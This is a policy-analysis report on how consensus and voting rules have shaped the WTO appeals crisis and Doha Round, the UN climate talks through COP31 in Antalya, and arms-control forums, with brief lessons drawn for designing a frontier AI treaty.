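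Posner and Sykes's *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014) briefly surveys the main voting systems and develops a theory of them, but does not test it statistically. According to Forethought's summary, they predict that groups of similar states will accept smaller majorities, as will states that place more weight on the future, which they expect to be richer. They find all the existing systems unsatisfactory, which they attribute to the difficulty of designing a rule that is efficient and also protects each member's legitimate interests. They argue that "quadratic voting" could in theory do both. Members would buy extra votes at a steeply rising price, which would let them show how strongly they felt about a decision. Posner and Sykes concede that governments may find the idea too unusual to adopt soon.

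Formal rules can be a poor guide to practice. Lockwood Payton (2010) notes that almost all international organisations have official voting rules, yet many often decide by consensus. Blake and Payton's dataset has no separate category for this practice. Gould's dataset does record consensus, and Gould discusses six competing explanations for its growing use in international organisations. Gould's emphasis on democratic governments need not contradict Blake and Payton's finding about democracy, because a government might accept majority voting in an organisation's charter but still prefer to avoid votes in practice.

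None of these comparisons can show how well consensus works, because states choose the rule to suit the problem. If security organisations that require unanimity make slow progress, the rule may be responsible, or the subject may be so sensitive that members would have ignored a majority vote. The samples also leave out organisations that governments never founded because they could not agree on a voting rule. And counting organisations gives a small commodity association the same weight as the WTO.

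In a survey that Forethought cites, people who work in international organisations rated organisations with consensus rules as worse at solving problems. These ratings are opinions, and they may partly reflect the harder problems that such organisations take on. Researchers would need to compare similar decisions made under different rules to separate the effect of the rule from that of the subject matter.

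## How did the consensus rule stall the World Trade Organization?

The WTO offers some evidence on how much a decision rule matters, because its 166 members use different rules for different decisions. No single government can veto a ruling in a trade dispute, but any government can veto the appointment of the judges who hear appeals. The United States has used that veto to close the appeals court.

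### The votes that members could hold

Under Article IX of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (1994), members first seek consensus. If they fail, the article normally requires a vote, decided by a majority of the votes cast. Each member has one vote, except the EU, which has as many votes as it has member states in the WTO. Some decisions need a larger majority, and a few have no voting procedure.

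| Decision | What happens if consensus fails |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | A majority of votes cast decides |
| Admitting a new member | Two-thirds of members can approve it |
| Waiving an obligation or adopting an official interpretation | Three-quarters of members can approve it |
| Changing the consensus rule | Two-thirds can put the change forward, but every member must accept it |
| Appointing appeal judges | The decision fails |
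| Amending the rules on disputes | The decision fails |
| Adding a plurilateral agreement to the rulebook | The decision fails |

Members hardly ever use these voting rules. Wolfe and Ungphakorn write in *Trade, Law and Development* that even the 1995 vote to admit Ecuador was a mistake, because a consensus already existed. In 1999 some members wanted a vote to settle a deadlock over the next director-general, but the membership rejected the idea for fear that it would lead to votes on bigger issues. Members mainly worry that an outvoted government would refuse to carry out the decision. Opponents could also prevent a vote by blocking the meeting's agenda.

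Australia has argued that members could start voting without changing the treaty, because Article IX already permits it and the veto rests on habit. The African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific Group reply that about 75 years of practice have made consensus the operative rule, as the South Centre explains. The wording of Article IX supports Australia, since a matter without consensus "shall be decided by voting". But members are unlikely to use that right while most of them think a vote could wreck the organisation. Voting under Article IX would also not help with appointing appeal judges, which the article leaves to the separate rules on disputes, and those require consensus.

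### How the United States closed the appeals court

Under the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, one country could block a ruling that went against it. The WTO's founders removed this veto by adopting reverse consensus, so a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. They also gave either side the right to appeal to the Appellate Body on points of law after a panel rules on the dispute.

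The Appellate Body has seven seats, and it needs at least three judges to decide an appeal. Judges serve four-year terms, with a limit of two. The Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all WTO members, appoints them by ordinary consensus.

Hart and Murrill (2021) trace how the United States came to block these appointments in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, a report for the US Congress. In 2011, the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, whom the United States had nominated. In 2014, it opposed Kenya's nominee, James Gathii. In 2016, it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, complaining of "abstract discussions" in his opinions, although members later filled his seat.

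President Donald Trump's first administration went further and blocked every appointment as the judges' terms expired. On 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three judges it needed to decide appeals. The last judge left in November 2020. President Joe Biden's administration kept up the block, as has Trump's second. By 23 June 2026 the United States had rejected 98 requests to fill the seats, the latest from 130 members, according to Kanth's *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis* (2026). Because the judges served fixed terms, the United States only had to object at each meeting and wait for them to leave.

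The United States accused the Appellate Body of exceeding its mandate. Hart and Murrill list its procedural complaints:

- The judges missed the 90-day deadline for deciding appeals.
- They let colleagues whose terms had ended finish their cases.
- They reviewed panels' findings of fact, although appeals should concern only law.
- They gave opinions on questions that the dispute did not require them to settle.
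- They treated earlier rulings as binding precedent.
- They declined to make recommendations about measures that had expired during a case.
- They encroached on the work of other WTO bodies.

The United States also argued that the judges had created obligations it had never accepted, especially on subsidies and duties on unfairly priced imports. Some other WTO members shared some of these concerns. The Appellate Body's defenders answered that it had too few resources and had to interpret vague treaty language. In 2016 all its living former judges wrote that a government's disagreement with a decision did not mean the judges had exceeded their mandate.

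The consensus rule probably made this conflict worse. Members can in principle correct a ruling they dislike by adopting an official interpretation with a three-quarters majority, but they do not hold such votes. Ehlermann and Ehring warned in *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* that the consensus practice could cause deadlock and leave members unable to respond with legislation. A government that objected to the judges' reading of a vague clause therefore had little hope of getting the clause rewritten, and blocking appointments was one of the few ways it could still apply pressure.

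The founders had prevented any single member from vetoing a ruling, but any member could still block the appointment of judges. The other members could not remove this veto by changing the procedure, because amendments to the rules on disputes also need consensus. Drafters of a frontier AI treaty could avoid this weakness by letting a majority appoint the chief inspector, or by keeping the existing inspector in office until the parties agree on a successor. The American complaint about judges staying past their terms to finish cases suggests that some governments would resist the second solution.

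### What happens to an appeal now

Panels still hear disputes, but a losing government can appeal to a court that has no judges. While the appeal is pending, the other members cannot adopt the panel's ruling. They therefore cannot supervise compliance or authorise the winner to retaliate with trade restrictions, unless both sides agree to treat the ruling as final. Appealing "into the void", as trade specialists call it, gives the losing side back much of the veto it had under the GATT.

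On 24 February 2026 the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body for the 95th time, keeping it unable to function. At the same meeting, it appealed to that body against a ruling on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). It had earlier appealed rulings against the tariffs that Trump justified on security grounds in his first term. Other countries have copied the tactic, including Indonesia, which used it in 2022 after losing a case that the EU had brought over Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore.

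The threat of such an appeal also affects cases where nobody has appealed yet. At a meeting in April 2026, members considered two disputing parties' request for more time to consult before the WTO acted on a panel report. The decision left either party free to appeal before then. The United States supported it, according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), and then again refused to fill the court that would hear the appeal.

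In April 2020 the EU and several other members, without the United States, created a substitute for the Appellate Body called the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). WTO rules already let the two sides in a dispute agree to arbitration. MPIA members promise to use this option for appeals against one another while the Appellate Body cannot sit. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten decide each appeal, and both sides must accept the result. The United States could not block the arrangement because only the participants had to agree to it.

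By mid-2025 the MPIA covered more than fifty WTO members, counting each EU country separately. Members included China, Japan, Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom, but not India or the United States. MPIA arbitrators had decided two appeals. The first, in December 2022, concerned Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Europe. The second, in July 2025, concerned Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad. The arbitrators overturned part of the panel's ruling and found against China.

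The MPIA has handled only two cases in five years, though the prospect of a binding appeal can also encourage governments to settle. Its greater limitation is its membership. The United States has not joined, so when a country wins a case against it, the United States can still block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

### The Doha Round and the cost of linking issues

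Members also need consensus to write new trade rules. In 2001 they launched the Doha Round, a set of negotiations on farming, industrial goods, services and other subjects. They treated it as a "single undertaking", which meant they could not finalize any part until they had agreed on all of it.

Combining subjects lets a government accept a loss on one in exchange for a gain on another. This method had worked in the Uruguay Round of 1986–94, which created the WTO. In Wolfe and Ungphakorn's example, members traded new rules on intellectual property for lower barriers to textiles.

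Suppose country A would gain 6 from a farm deal and lose 2 from a services deal, while country B would lose 2 from the farm deal and gain 6 from the services deal. If they decide on each deal separately, B vetoes the farm deal and A vetoes the services deal. If the deals are packaged together, both countries accept because each gains 4 overall.

If the talks also include country C, which would lose 1 from the farm deal and is unaffected by the services deal, C can veto the package and so stop a services deal in which it has no stake. It can also demand much more than 1 for its consent, because A and B stand to gain 8 between them. Each added subject creates new opportunities for exchange, but it may also give another country a reason to block the whole package.

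The Doha talks broke down in July 2008, largely over how far developing countries could raise tariffs to protect their farmers from import surges, with the United States and India on opposite sides. Wolfe and Ungphakorn partly blame the package approach for the round's failure, since it can become a "straitjacket". Members later agreed on some of the subjects separately, including customs procedures in 2013 and some fishing subsidies in 2022.

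Governments could still link subjects informally. At the 2024 ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi, India blocked a plan for two more years of farm talks, although the plan would have created no obligations. As in 2014, India was holding out for a decision on its subsidies for public food stocks.

### Yaoundé and the talks on reform

Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026 for the WTO's 14th ministerial conference, but left without an overall declaration or a work programme for reforming the organisation (Borlini, *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future*, 2026). They also failed to agree on a package for the least developed countries, renew the moratorium on e-commerce duties or add an investment agreement to the rulebook. But they adopted decisions on helping small economies and on easing the application of product and food-safety rules for developing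 countries, and agreed to keep negotiating on fishing subsidies.

The conference chair, Cameroon's trade minister, said that members had run out of time. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026), a post by Ungphakorn and Wolfe, comments that this is what usually happens when a meeting is deadlocked. Cameroon pointed to a more practical problem in September, when it wrote in a paper to the other members that most ministers leave after about two days, before the decisions begin. Better scheduling might have rescued the reform programme, which ministers had nearly completed according to the United States Studies Centre's *By the numbers*, but the programme was only a plan for further talks.

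Those talks resumed in Geneva, where Japan's ambassador, Katsuro Nagai, led a separate track on decision-making. In August he reported that no member questioned consensus itself, according to Kanth's *Decision-making track grapples with key issues* (2026). Members disagree about how a member may use its veto, and the South Centre sets out the main positions.

The EU wants members to use consensus "responsibly" and to be accountable when they block decisions. It would apply a lighter standard to day-to-day business than to major decisions, and would prevent one member or a small group from keeping plurilateral agreements out of the WTO rulebook.

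The United States proposes that willing members first operate a new agreement outside the WTO for a fixed period. They could then add it to the WTO rulebook if enough members had joined, but it would stay outside if a non-participant objected. The United States also wants an official interpretation that would let each government judge for itself when national security justifies a trade restriction. The treaty allows three-quarters of members to adopt such an interpretation, so the United States is relying on one of the voting provisions that members avoid. Another of its priorities is to change the principle that members must treat their trading partners equally.

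India defends the existing rule without qualification. It argues that the treaty lets members add only "trade agreements" to the rulebook, and that investment falls outside the WTO's mandate. In September it circulated a paper on safeguards for plurilateral agreements, which suggests some willingness to discuss the terms on which it might accept such agreements.

India has a strong position in these talks because every member would have to accept an amendment to Article IX or to the rule on adding plurilateral agreements. Members could adopt smaller changes through their rules of procedure, such as a "silence procedure", which treats a proposal as accepted if nobody objects by a deadline. The South Centre warns that an overstretched delegation might then consent by missing a document. The concern is realistic. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'*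 (2026) reports that several small delegations complained in October that they could not keep up with the number of meetings on reform.

The WTO (2026) said that members had welcomed a shift towards more substantive discussions at a session on 23 October. Ungphakorn was less impressed, and in Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) he judged that members were keeping the discussion alive until politics allowed real movement. Norway's ambassador, Petter Ølberg, who led the reform talks before Yaoundé, said, "Are we stuck? Yes." Members scheduled more meetings for November and a session for ambassadors on 9 December, but they are aiming for an outcome only at the next ministerial conference, due in 2028.

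### Did politics or the rule cause the deadlock?

Many members told Nagai that the main problem was a lack of trust rather than the consensus rule, and they attributed the lack of trust partly to broken promises. There is a good case for this view. Governments created the WTO by consensus in 1994 and agreed on fishing subsidies by consensus in 2022, so the rule alone does not prevent agreement. China and India have also become much more powerful since the 1990s, and the United States has turned against trade rules it helped to write. If the other members had outvoted the United States and refilled the Appellate Body, it might have ignored the rulings or left the WTO.

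However, the same governments have obtained different results under different rules. About seventy members negotiated new rules on how governments regulate services, such as their licensing procedures, and each wrote them into its own list of commitments. Other members can delay such changes but not stop them indefinitely. India and South Africa resisted, but arbitrators overruled a technical objection and, as Wolfe and Ungphakorn report, the WTO has certified most of the changes. The investment agreement has more support, with 131 participants, but it needs consensus to enter the rulebook. Its supporters have failed twelve times to get it added, mainly because of India, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because India objects more broadly to investment rules than to services rules, but it suggests that the decision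 rule had a large effect.

The United States disliked many of the Appellate Body's rulings before 2019 but could not veto individual rulings, because under reverse consensus each one took effect unless every member agreed to reject it. It was able to block appointments to the Appellate Body because those needed ordinary consensus, which any one member could withhold.

The United States and India objected because of political conflict, but the consensus rule allowed their objections to stop everyone else from going ahead. Majority voting could have kept the appeals court open for disputes among the 165 members other than the United States, but it could not have made the United States obey a ruling, or made the United States and India accept a farm deal that neither wanted.

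## Why did the climate talks never adopt a voting rule?

WTO members have voting rules but hardly ever use them. Governments in the UN climate talks could not agree on a voting rule, and since 1995 they have negotiated under rules of procedure that they have never formally adopted.

The talks take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a 1992 treaty with nearly 200 parties. The parties meet every year as the Conference of the Parties (COP). Their 31st meeting, COP31, was in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026.

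### Draft rule 42

Article 7 of the convention required the parties to adopt rules of procedure at their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, and allowed those rules to include majority votes. One version of the proposed voting rule, draft rule 42, would have let a two-thirds majority of the parties voting decide a matter of substance if every effort at consensus had failed. Another would have kept consensus for most such decisions.

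Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters opposed majority voting, especially on new protocols, the separate treaties that parties can add to the convention. A protocol could restrict the burning of oil, and most other countries had less to lose from that. Many rich countries wanted consensus on finance because they feared that developing countries, which were a large majority, could outvote them.

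The parties settled for applying the draft rules without rule 42, the voting rule, and have done so at every conference since. Article 7 requires consensus to adopt the rules, so any party that opposes the voting rule can keep it out.

The parties could try to introduce voting by amending the convention, because Article 15 allows three-quarters of those voting to adopt an amendment if consensus fails. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed an amendment to Articles 7 and 18 that would allow a three-quarters vote as a last resort. But an amendment enters into force only after three-quarters of all parties have ratified it, and then only for those that have. Parties that had not ratified could argue that the old procedure still applied to them, which would leave the conference with two decision rules.

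Opponents have not had to test that argument, because the proposal has never come to a vote. Goodfellow, an Australian blogger who campaigns for a fallback vote, records in *The COP we need* (2026) that on the first day in Antalya the parties again held it "in abeyance", meaning they postponed it without discussion.

### How the chair decides whether there is consensus

Neither the convention nor the draft rules define consensus, so the conference president has to judge whether it exists. A party can appeal, but under draft rule 34, which does apply, the president's ruling stands unless a majority votes to overturn it. A president who overrules one or two objectors is therefore fairly unlikely to be overturned if the other parties support the ruling.

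| Conference | Who objected | The chair's ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Several developing countries, including Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan | No consensus | The conference "took note" of the accord |
| Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia | Consensus | The agreements took effect |
| Doha, 2012 | Russia, with Belarus and Ukraine | Consensus, with Russia's objection on record | The amendment passed, and Russia retaliated |
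| Antalya, 2026 | The EU, the UK, Norway and several vulnerable countries | No consensus | The main decision failed |

In the final hours of the Copenhagen conference, a small group of leaders, including those of the United States and China, wrote an accord. It set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C and included a promise of $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. Several governments objected to its contents and to the closed meetings behind it. The conference "took note" of the accord, acknowledging it without adopting it, but more than 140 countries later associated themselves with it.

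A year later, the Cancún conference put most of the accord's substance into formal decisions. Bolivia objected that they were too weak. Patricia Espinosa, Mexico's foreign minister and the conference president, answered that consensus did not give one country a right of veto. She recorded the objection and declared the texts adopted. Bolivia protested that she had broken the rules, but the decisions stood.

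The Doha conference had to extend the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emission targets for industrialised countries. Russia objected to limits on the use of surplus emission allowances from the protocol's first period. The conference president, Abdullah bin Hamad al-Attiyah of Qatar, gavelled the package through while Russia's delegate was trying to speak. At the next session, in Bonn in June 2013, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine refused to accept the agenda of one of the convention's two permanent bodies unless it included decision-making. That body lost almost its whole two-week session. The Doha amendment took eight years to collect enough ratifications and entered into force on the last day of the period it covered.

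A president can thus adopt a text over a state's objection, but that state may then block something else. Size does not fully explain who gets overruled. In Baku in 2024, the president declared a new finance goal adopted before India could speak. India angrily rejected the goal afterwards, but the decision stood. The objectors in Copenhagen were mostly small or poor, yet they succeeded, probably because there were several of them and many other delegates also resented how the leaders had written the accord.

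### Three drafts in Antalya

Turkey and Australia shared the COP31 presidency. Turkey's environment minister, Murat Kurum, chaired the conference, and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, ran the negotiations and drafting. They wanted a "cover decision", a political statement that sums up a conference and sets its direction. The mood was already poor because the preparatory talks in June had ended in what *Bonn climate talks* (Gabbatiss and Lempriere, 2026) describes as gridlock.

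The main dispute was over fossil fuels. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, governments had called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". The main decisions of the next two conferences did not mention fossil fuels, and many countries wanted the phrase restored.

UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), the draft of 16 November, was mostly a list of demands, including a call for developed countries to reach net zero emissions by 2030, which they were unlikely to accept. The second draft, on 19 November, dropped a fossil fuel pledge, according to Deccan Chronicle's *COP31 Drops Fossil Fuel Pledge From Draft Deal* (2026).

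A coalition of vulnerable and richer countries then told the presidency in a letter that any deal must mention the transition away from fossil fuels. About 130 countries backed the letter, according to a Reuters report in MarineLink's *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse* (2026).

The third draft appeared early on Sunday 22 November, when the conference was already more than a day late. It still did not name fossil fuels, and only referred back to the Dubai decision as a whole. It also dropped a $120 billion target for helping poor countries adapt to climate change (The Straits Times, *Fossil fuels still missing from latest COP31 draft deal*, 2026). The "Antalya Pact", as the presidency called it, set a goal of meeting 35% of final energy demand with electricity by 2035. It also called for carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air, to grow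 to billion-tonne scale by the same year (Das, *COP31 ends with no major deal*, 2026).

In the closing session that afternoon, the EU, the UK, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize all objected, according to Goodfellow (2026), in *The COP We Need #6*. Their grounds differed:

- The EU would not endorse a decision that failed to mention the main cause of climate change.
- The Marshall Islands said the text's response to warming beyond 1.5°C would help oil and gas. Its lead negotiator also rejected the passage on carbon capture.
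- Vanuatu objected to accepting warming beyond 1.5°C without a credible way back below it.
- Belize said the text took countries further from the 1.5°C goal.
- Panama had warned in a letter that it would block any outcome that did not, among other things, open the way to majority voting.

Restoring the words "fossil fuels" would therefore have satisfied the EU more easily than some of the others.

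Kurum told the delegates, "I understand that there is no agreement on this text", and ruled that it had not been adopted, according to *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. He could not realistically have followed Espinosa's approach in Cancún, because he would have had to overrule the EU's 27 members and several of the countries most exposed to climate change, on a text about cutting emissions and paying for climate damage. The conference closed about 49 hours late, the longest overrun in the history of the talks.

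### Did the oil producers or the EU sink the pact?

Many of the negotiators who spoke to Reuters blamed Saudi Arabia. They said it maintained throughout the second week that the text must leave out fossil fuels and promote carbon capture. They also said that Saudi, Chinese and Russian officials repeatedly visited the presidency's offices on the last night while other delegations could not get a meeting. Turkey denied giving anyone preferential treatment. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, who spoke for the EU, said oil states had "hijacked" the conference. According to O'Brien, the presidency refused even a sentence acknowledging that some countries were already moving away from fossil fuels (Goodfellow 2026, *The COP We Need #7*).

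Saudi Arabia had strong reasons to resist. Oil supplied 52% of its public income in the first nine months of 2026, and a regional war had damaged the tourism and aviation industries that the kingdom hoped would replace oil, according to *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026), an AFP report published by Muser Press. Earlier conferences had often relied on the United States and China to broker a compromise, but the United States sent no delegation this time.

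Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. They write for the Third World Network, a research and advocacy group that often criticises rich countries. They report that many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact despite its weakness on finance, and that the EU had threatened to walk out over fossil fuels. BNN Bloomberg's *OPEC blames EU for COP31 collapse* (2026) reports that Haitham Al Ghais, secretary general of the oil exporters' organisation OPEC, also blamed the EU. He pointed out that the oil producers had not walked out, and he accused the EU of hypocrisy for relaxing its own energy rules. Kurum also called the EU's focus on fossil fuels a key obstacle, along with disputes over finance.

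The two sides disagree about how much support the EU had. Chatterjee and Kung say that negotiating groups representing more than 100 developing countries did not support the demand that the EU said 130 countries backed. The figures cannot both be right, since they add up to more than the number of parties. They may conflict partly because the two accounts describe different demands. Reuters describes a letter asking for a mention of the transition, while Chatterjee and Kung describe a demand to include Brazil's voluntary "roadmap" for carrying it out, which goes further. Negotiating groups also do not always speak for every member, and some small island and least developed countries appear to have been on both sides. Both accounts rely heavily on unnamed negotiators.

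Saudi Arabia was not among the states that formally blocked the pact. It did not need to be, because the text already met its main condition. Under consensus, a government can get a passage removed by threatening to object, then present itself as ready to compromise when the weakened text reaches the floor. This had happened before in Glasgow in 2021, where a draft called for phasing out coal power without carbon capture, but the adopted text called only for phasing it down and gave no deadline (Goodfellow 2026, *Chris Bowen should put COP voting reform on the table*).

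Bowen called the two positions "unbridgeable red lines", which seems fair on the evidence. The presidency had to decide which side's objection to risk. The EU had given way in Belém a year earlier and accepted a text that did not mention fossil fuels, so the hosts may have expected it to give way again.

### What the parties still adopted

The dispute over the pact did not stop the parties at the conference from adopting other texts, because consensus applies separately to each item on the agenda. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes these results as fairly limited or procedural. They included decisions on a new mechanism to help workers and communities through the shift to clean energy, and on support for countries struck by climate disasters. Chatterjee and Kung also list decisions on climate finance, national adaptation plans and technology.

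The parties could not agree on the programme for cutting emissions faster or on guidance about what national targets should contain. Under draft rule 16, both items pass automatically to the next conference. Much of the work most directly about reducing emissions stalled, although the parties did adopt something on finance, which was just as contentious.

Some governments also made promises outside the formal decisions, where they didn't need consensus. About eighty signed up to the 35% electricity target, and others are working together on plans to move away from fossil fuels.

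Climate negotiators avoid the all-or-nothing approach of the WTO's Doha Round in their technical decisions but repeat it in the cover decision, which combines fossil fuels, finance, adaptation and science. On the last night in Antalya, one developing country asked the presidency to give up cover decisions. Another suggested that the hosts publish a declaration in their own name and keep formal decisions for matters everyone agreed on.

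### Attempts to introduce voting

The parties had also discussed the decision rule in Antalya. On 12 November Tuvalu asked for a working group or similar process to examine the options for voting. Monaco supported the idea, but the Arab Group opposed it and "stressed that consensus was the only way forward", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a daily record of UN environmental talks, as quoted by Goodfellow. The Environmental Integrity Group, a bloc that includes Mexico and Switzerland, wanted the parties to adopt the draft rules with the voting rule included. It also proposed sunset clauses for agenda items held in abeyance. The parties agreed on none of this, and the item on decision-making also passed to the next conference.

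Panama went furthest, asking in its letter for decisions by simple majority when consensus failed, as in the UN General Assembly. Former US vice-president Al Gore proposed a supermajority instead, and called it "literally insane" that Saudi Arabia had a de facto veto.

The size of the required majority would matter a great deal. Suppose 195 countries had voted in Antalya on a text that named fossil fuels, and all 130 countries said to back the coalition's letter had voted for it. The text would have passed easily under Panama's rule. It would have received exactly the two-thirds that one version of draft rule 42 required, but fallen 17 votes short of the three-quarters that Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed. If Chatterjee and Kung are right that more than 100 countries did not support the demand, and those countries had voted against the text, it would have failed under all three rules.

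Countries that want faster action would also lose some votes. A developing-country majority could adopt a finance target that rich countries had rejected. As at the WTO, the outvoted governments might not comply. But a vote to name fossil fuels would give governments, investors and courts a clear statement of what most countries had decided, and the next presidency would not have to draft its text around one exporter's objections.

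On 3 December the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, announced changes to how the climate secretariat works, including closer advice to each presidency and year-round diplomacy to find obstacles earlier. The changes do not end consensus, which Stiell has no power to do, but he offered support if the parties asked for "further evolution of the process", according to The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026).

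### What self-set targets gained and gave up

The failure in Antalya did not cancel any country's climate target. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government writes its own target, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. No other government has to approve it, so nobody can veto it.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments negotiated binding emission targets for industrialised countries, while developing countries, including China, had none. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and Japan and Russia refused targets for the second commitment period. In Paris, governments stopped negotiating each country's target, and almost every state joined. The Paris Agreement needed ratification by 55 parties that produced at least 55% of the world's emissions, so no single country could hold it up, and it entered into force in less than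 a year.

In return, they lost control over whether the targets were high enough. A party must submit a target and report on its progress, but has no legal duty to meet the target. IISD's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025), from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, found that most governments had submitted their latest targets late and that the combined effort was still insufficient. By 9 November 2026, some 21 months after the deadline, 163 parties had submitted a new target and about 35 had not.

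The draft decision of 16 November gives a rough measure of the results. Before the Paris Agreement, some projections put warming at more than 4°C. If governments fully carry out their current national plans, it would be about 2.6°C, which is still above the agreement's goal of well below 2°C. It is hard to know how much of the improvement is due to the agreement, because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries also became much cheaper over the same years.

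Letting states set their own targets did not keep every important state in the Paris Agreement. The United States could join without a Senate vote, partly because the agreement did not make the US target binding. But a new president could leave just as easily, and the United States has now withdrawn twice.

Governments could design an AI agreement in the same way, with each state setting its own compute threshold and reporting on it. The United States and China would find that much easier to accept than a limit set by others. Emissions add up across countries, so one country's cut reduces the damage even if its neighbour does nothing. But if the danger from AI comes from a single very capable system, thirty-nine cautious thresholds would offer little protection against one state that set its own too high.

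## What have vetoes done to arms control, including talks on AI weapons?

A government that gives up a weapon may be worse off if its rival keeps it, so states have usually negotiated arms-control treaties in bodies where nobody can outvote a military power. Single states have used that protection to block treaties at every stage, and several times a majority has responded by making a treaty elsewhere.

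### Blocking the agenda, entry into force, inspections and reviews

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members, including every nuclear-armed state, and takes all its decisions by consensus. Its members completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and almost completed a nuclear test ban in 1996, but they have not negotiated a treaty since. Before they can start negotiating, they must agree on a programme of work, which expires at the end of each year. A state that opposes a treaty can therefore block negotiations by withholding its consent from the programme each year, without having to argue against the treaty's text.

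The next treaty on the list was a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. For several years China wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, and the United States refused. In 2009 the members adopted a programme that included the production ban. Pakistan let it pass but then blocked the practical arrangements for the talks, and the programme expired. Pakistan has opposed the negotiations ever since, arguing that a ban on new production would lock in India's advantage in existing stocks. Majority voting would not have removed that concern, and Pakistan would probably have refused to join the treaty, but its veto also prevented the other 64 members from drafting a text in the Conference.

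States got the nuclear test ban past one veto, only to be stopped by another. India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to three. But to take effect, the treaty required ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a ratification clause that would bring in India, Pakistan and Israel. India objected that the clause pressured it to join a treaty it had already rejected.

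More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 that must ratify it before it can enter into force are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position. If only one of the nine ratified, it would accept a legal commitment without bringing the treaty into force.

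The unfinished treaty has still had some effect. Its preparatory organisation runs more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected North Korea's nuclear tests, and no other country announced a test between 1998 and 2025. But member states cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. The treaty's list of required states reflects who had reactors in the 1990s. A similar list in an AI treaty, based on which states have large data centres, would probably become outdated much sooner.

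The dispute over biological weapons was about verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but provides no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after joining. From 1995 the parties negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and the approach behind it. It argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch violators, because a small laboratory can do both legitimate and forbidden work, and that they might expose American biodefence research and company secrets.

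The other parties could have finished the protocol among themselves, but they gave up because few saw much point in inspecting everyone except the country with the largest biotechnology industry. The American argument about detection was serious, but rejecting the whole approach left the parties with no inspections to improve. China would raise a similar objection to inspections of AI data centres, if Chatham House is right about its position.

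A veto does less damage when it blocks only a review. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to assess it, and they adopt the concluding document by consensus. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada blocked the document over a plan for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. Israel, which is not a party to the treaty, also opposed the plan. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the document over passages on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces were occupying. The treaty remained in force both times because its parties had made it permanent in 1995.

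The eleventh review conference was held in New York in April and May 2026. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports that nuclear-armed states continued to resist disarmament commitments that year and spent more on their arsenals. States without nuclear weapons have complained about this since the 1970s. They promised not to acquire such weapons partly in exchange for disarmament, so repeated failure to agree on it weakens their reason to stay in the treaty.

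### How autonomous weapons reached the 2026 conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its restrictions are in five protocols, each covering one type of weapon and binding only the states that accept it. Russia's refusal to allow negotiations on autonomous weapons therefore blocked a protocol it would have had no duty to join.

Consensus has worked in this forum before. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind people, in a protocol that the United States, Russia and China later accepted. Hardly any army depended on such lasers at the time. Militaries are much further along with autonomous weapons. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the US Defense Department set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

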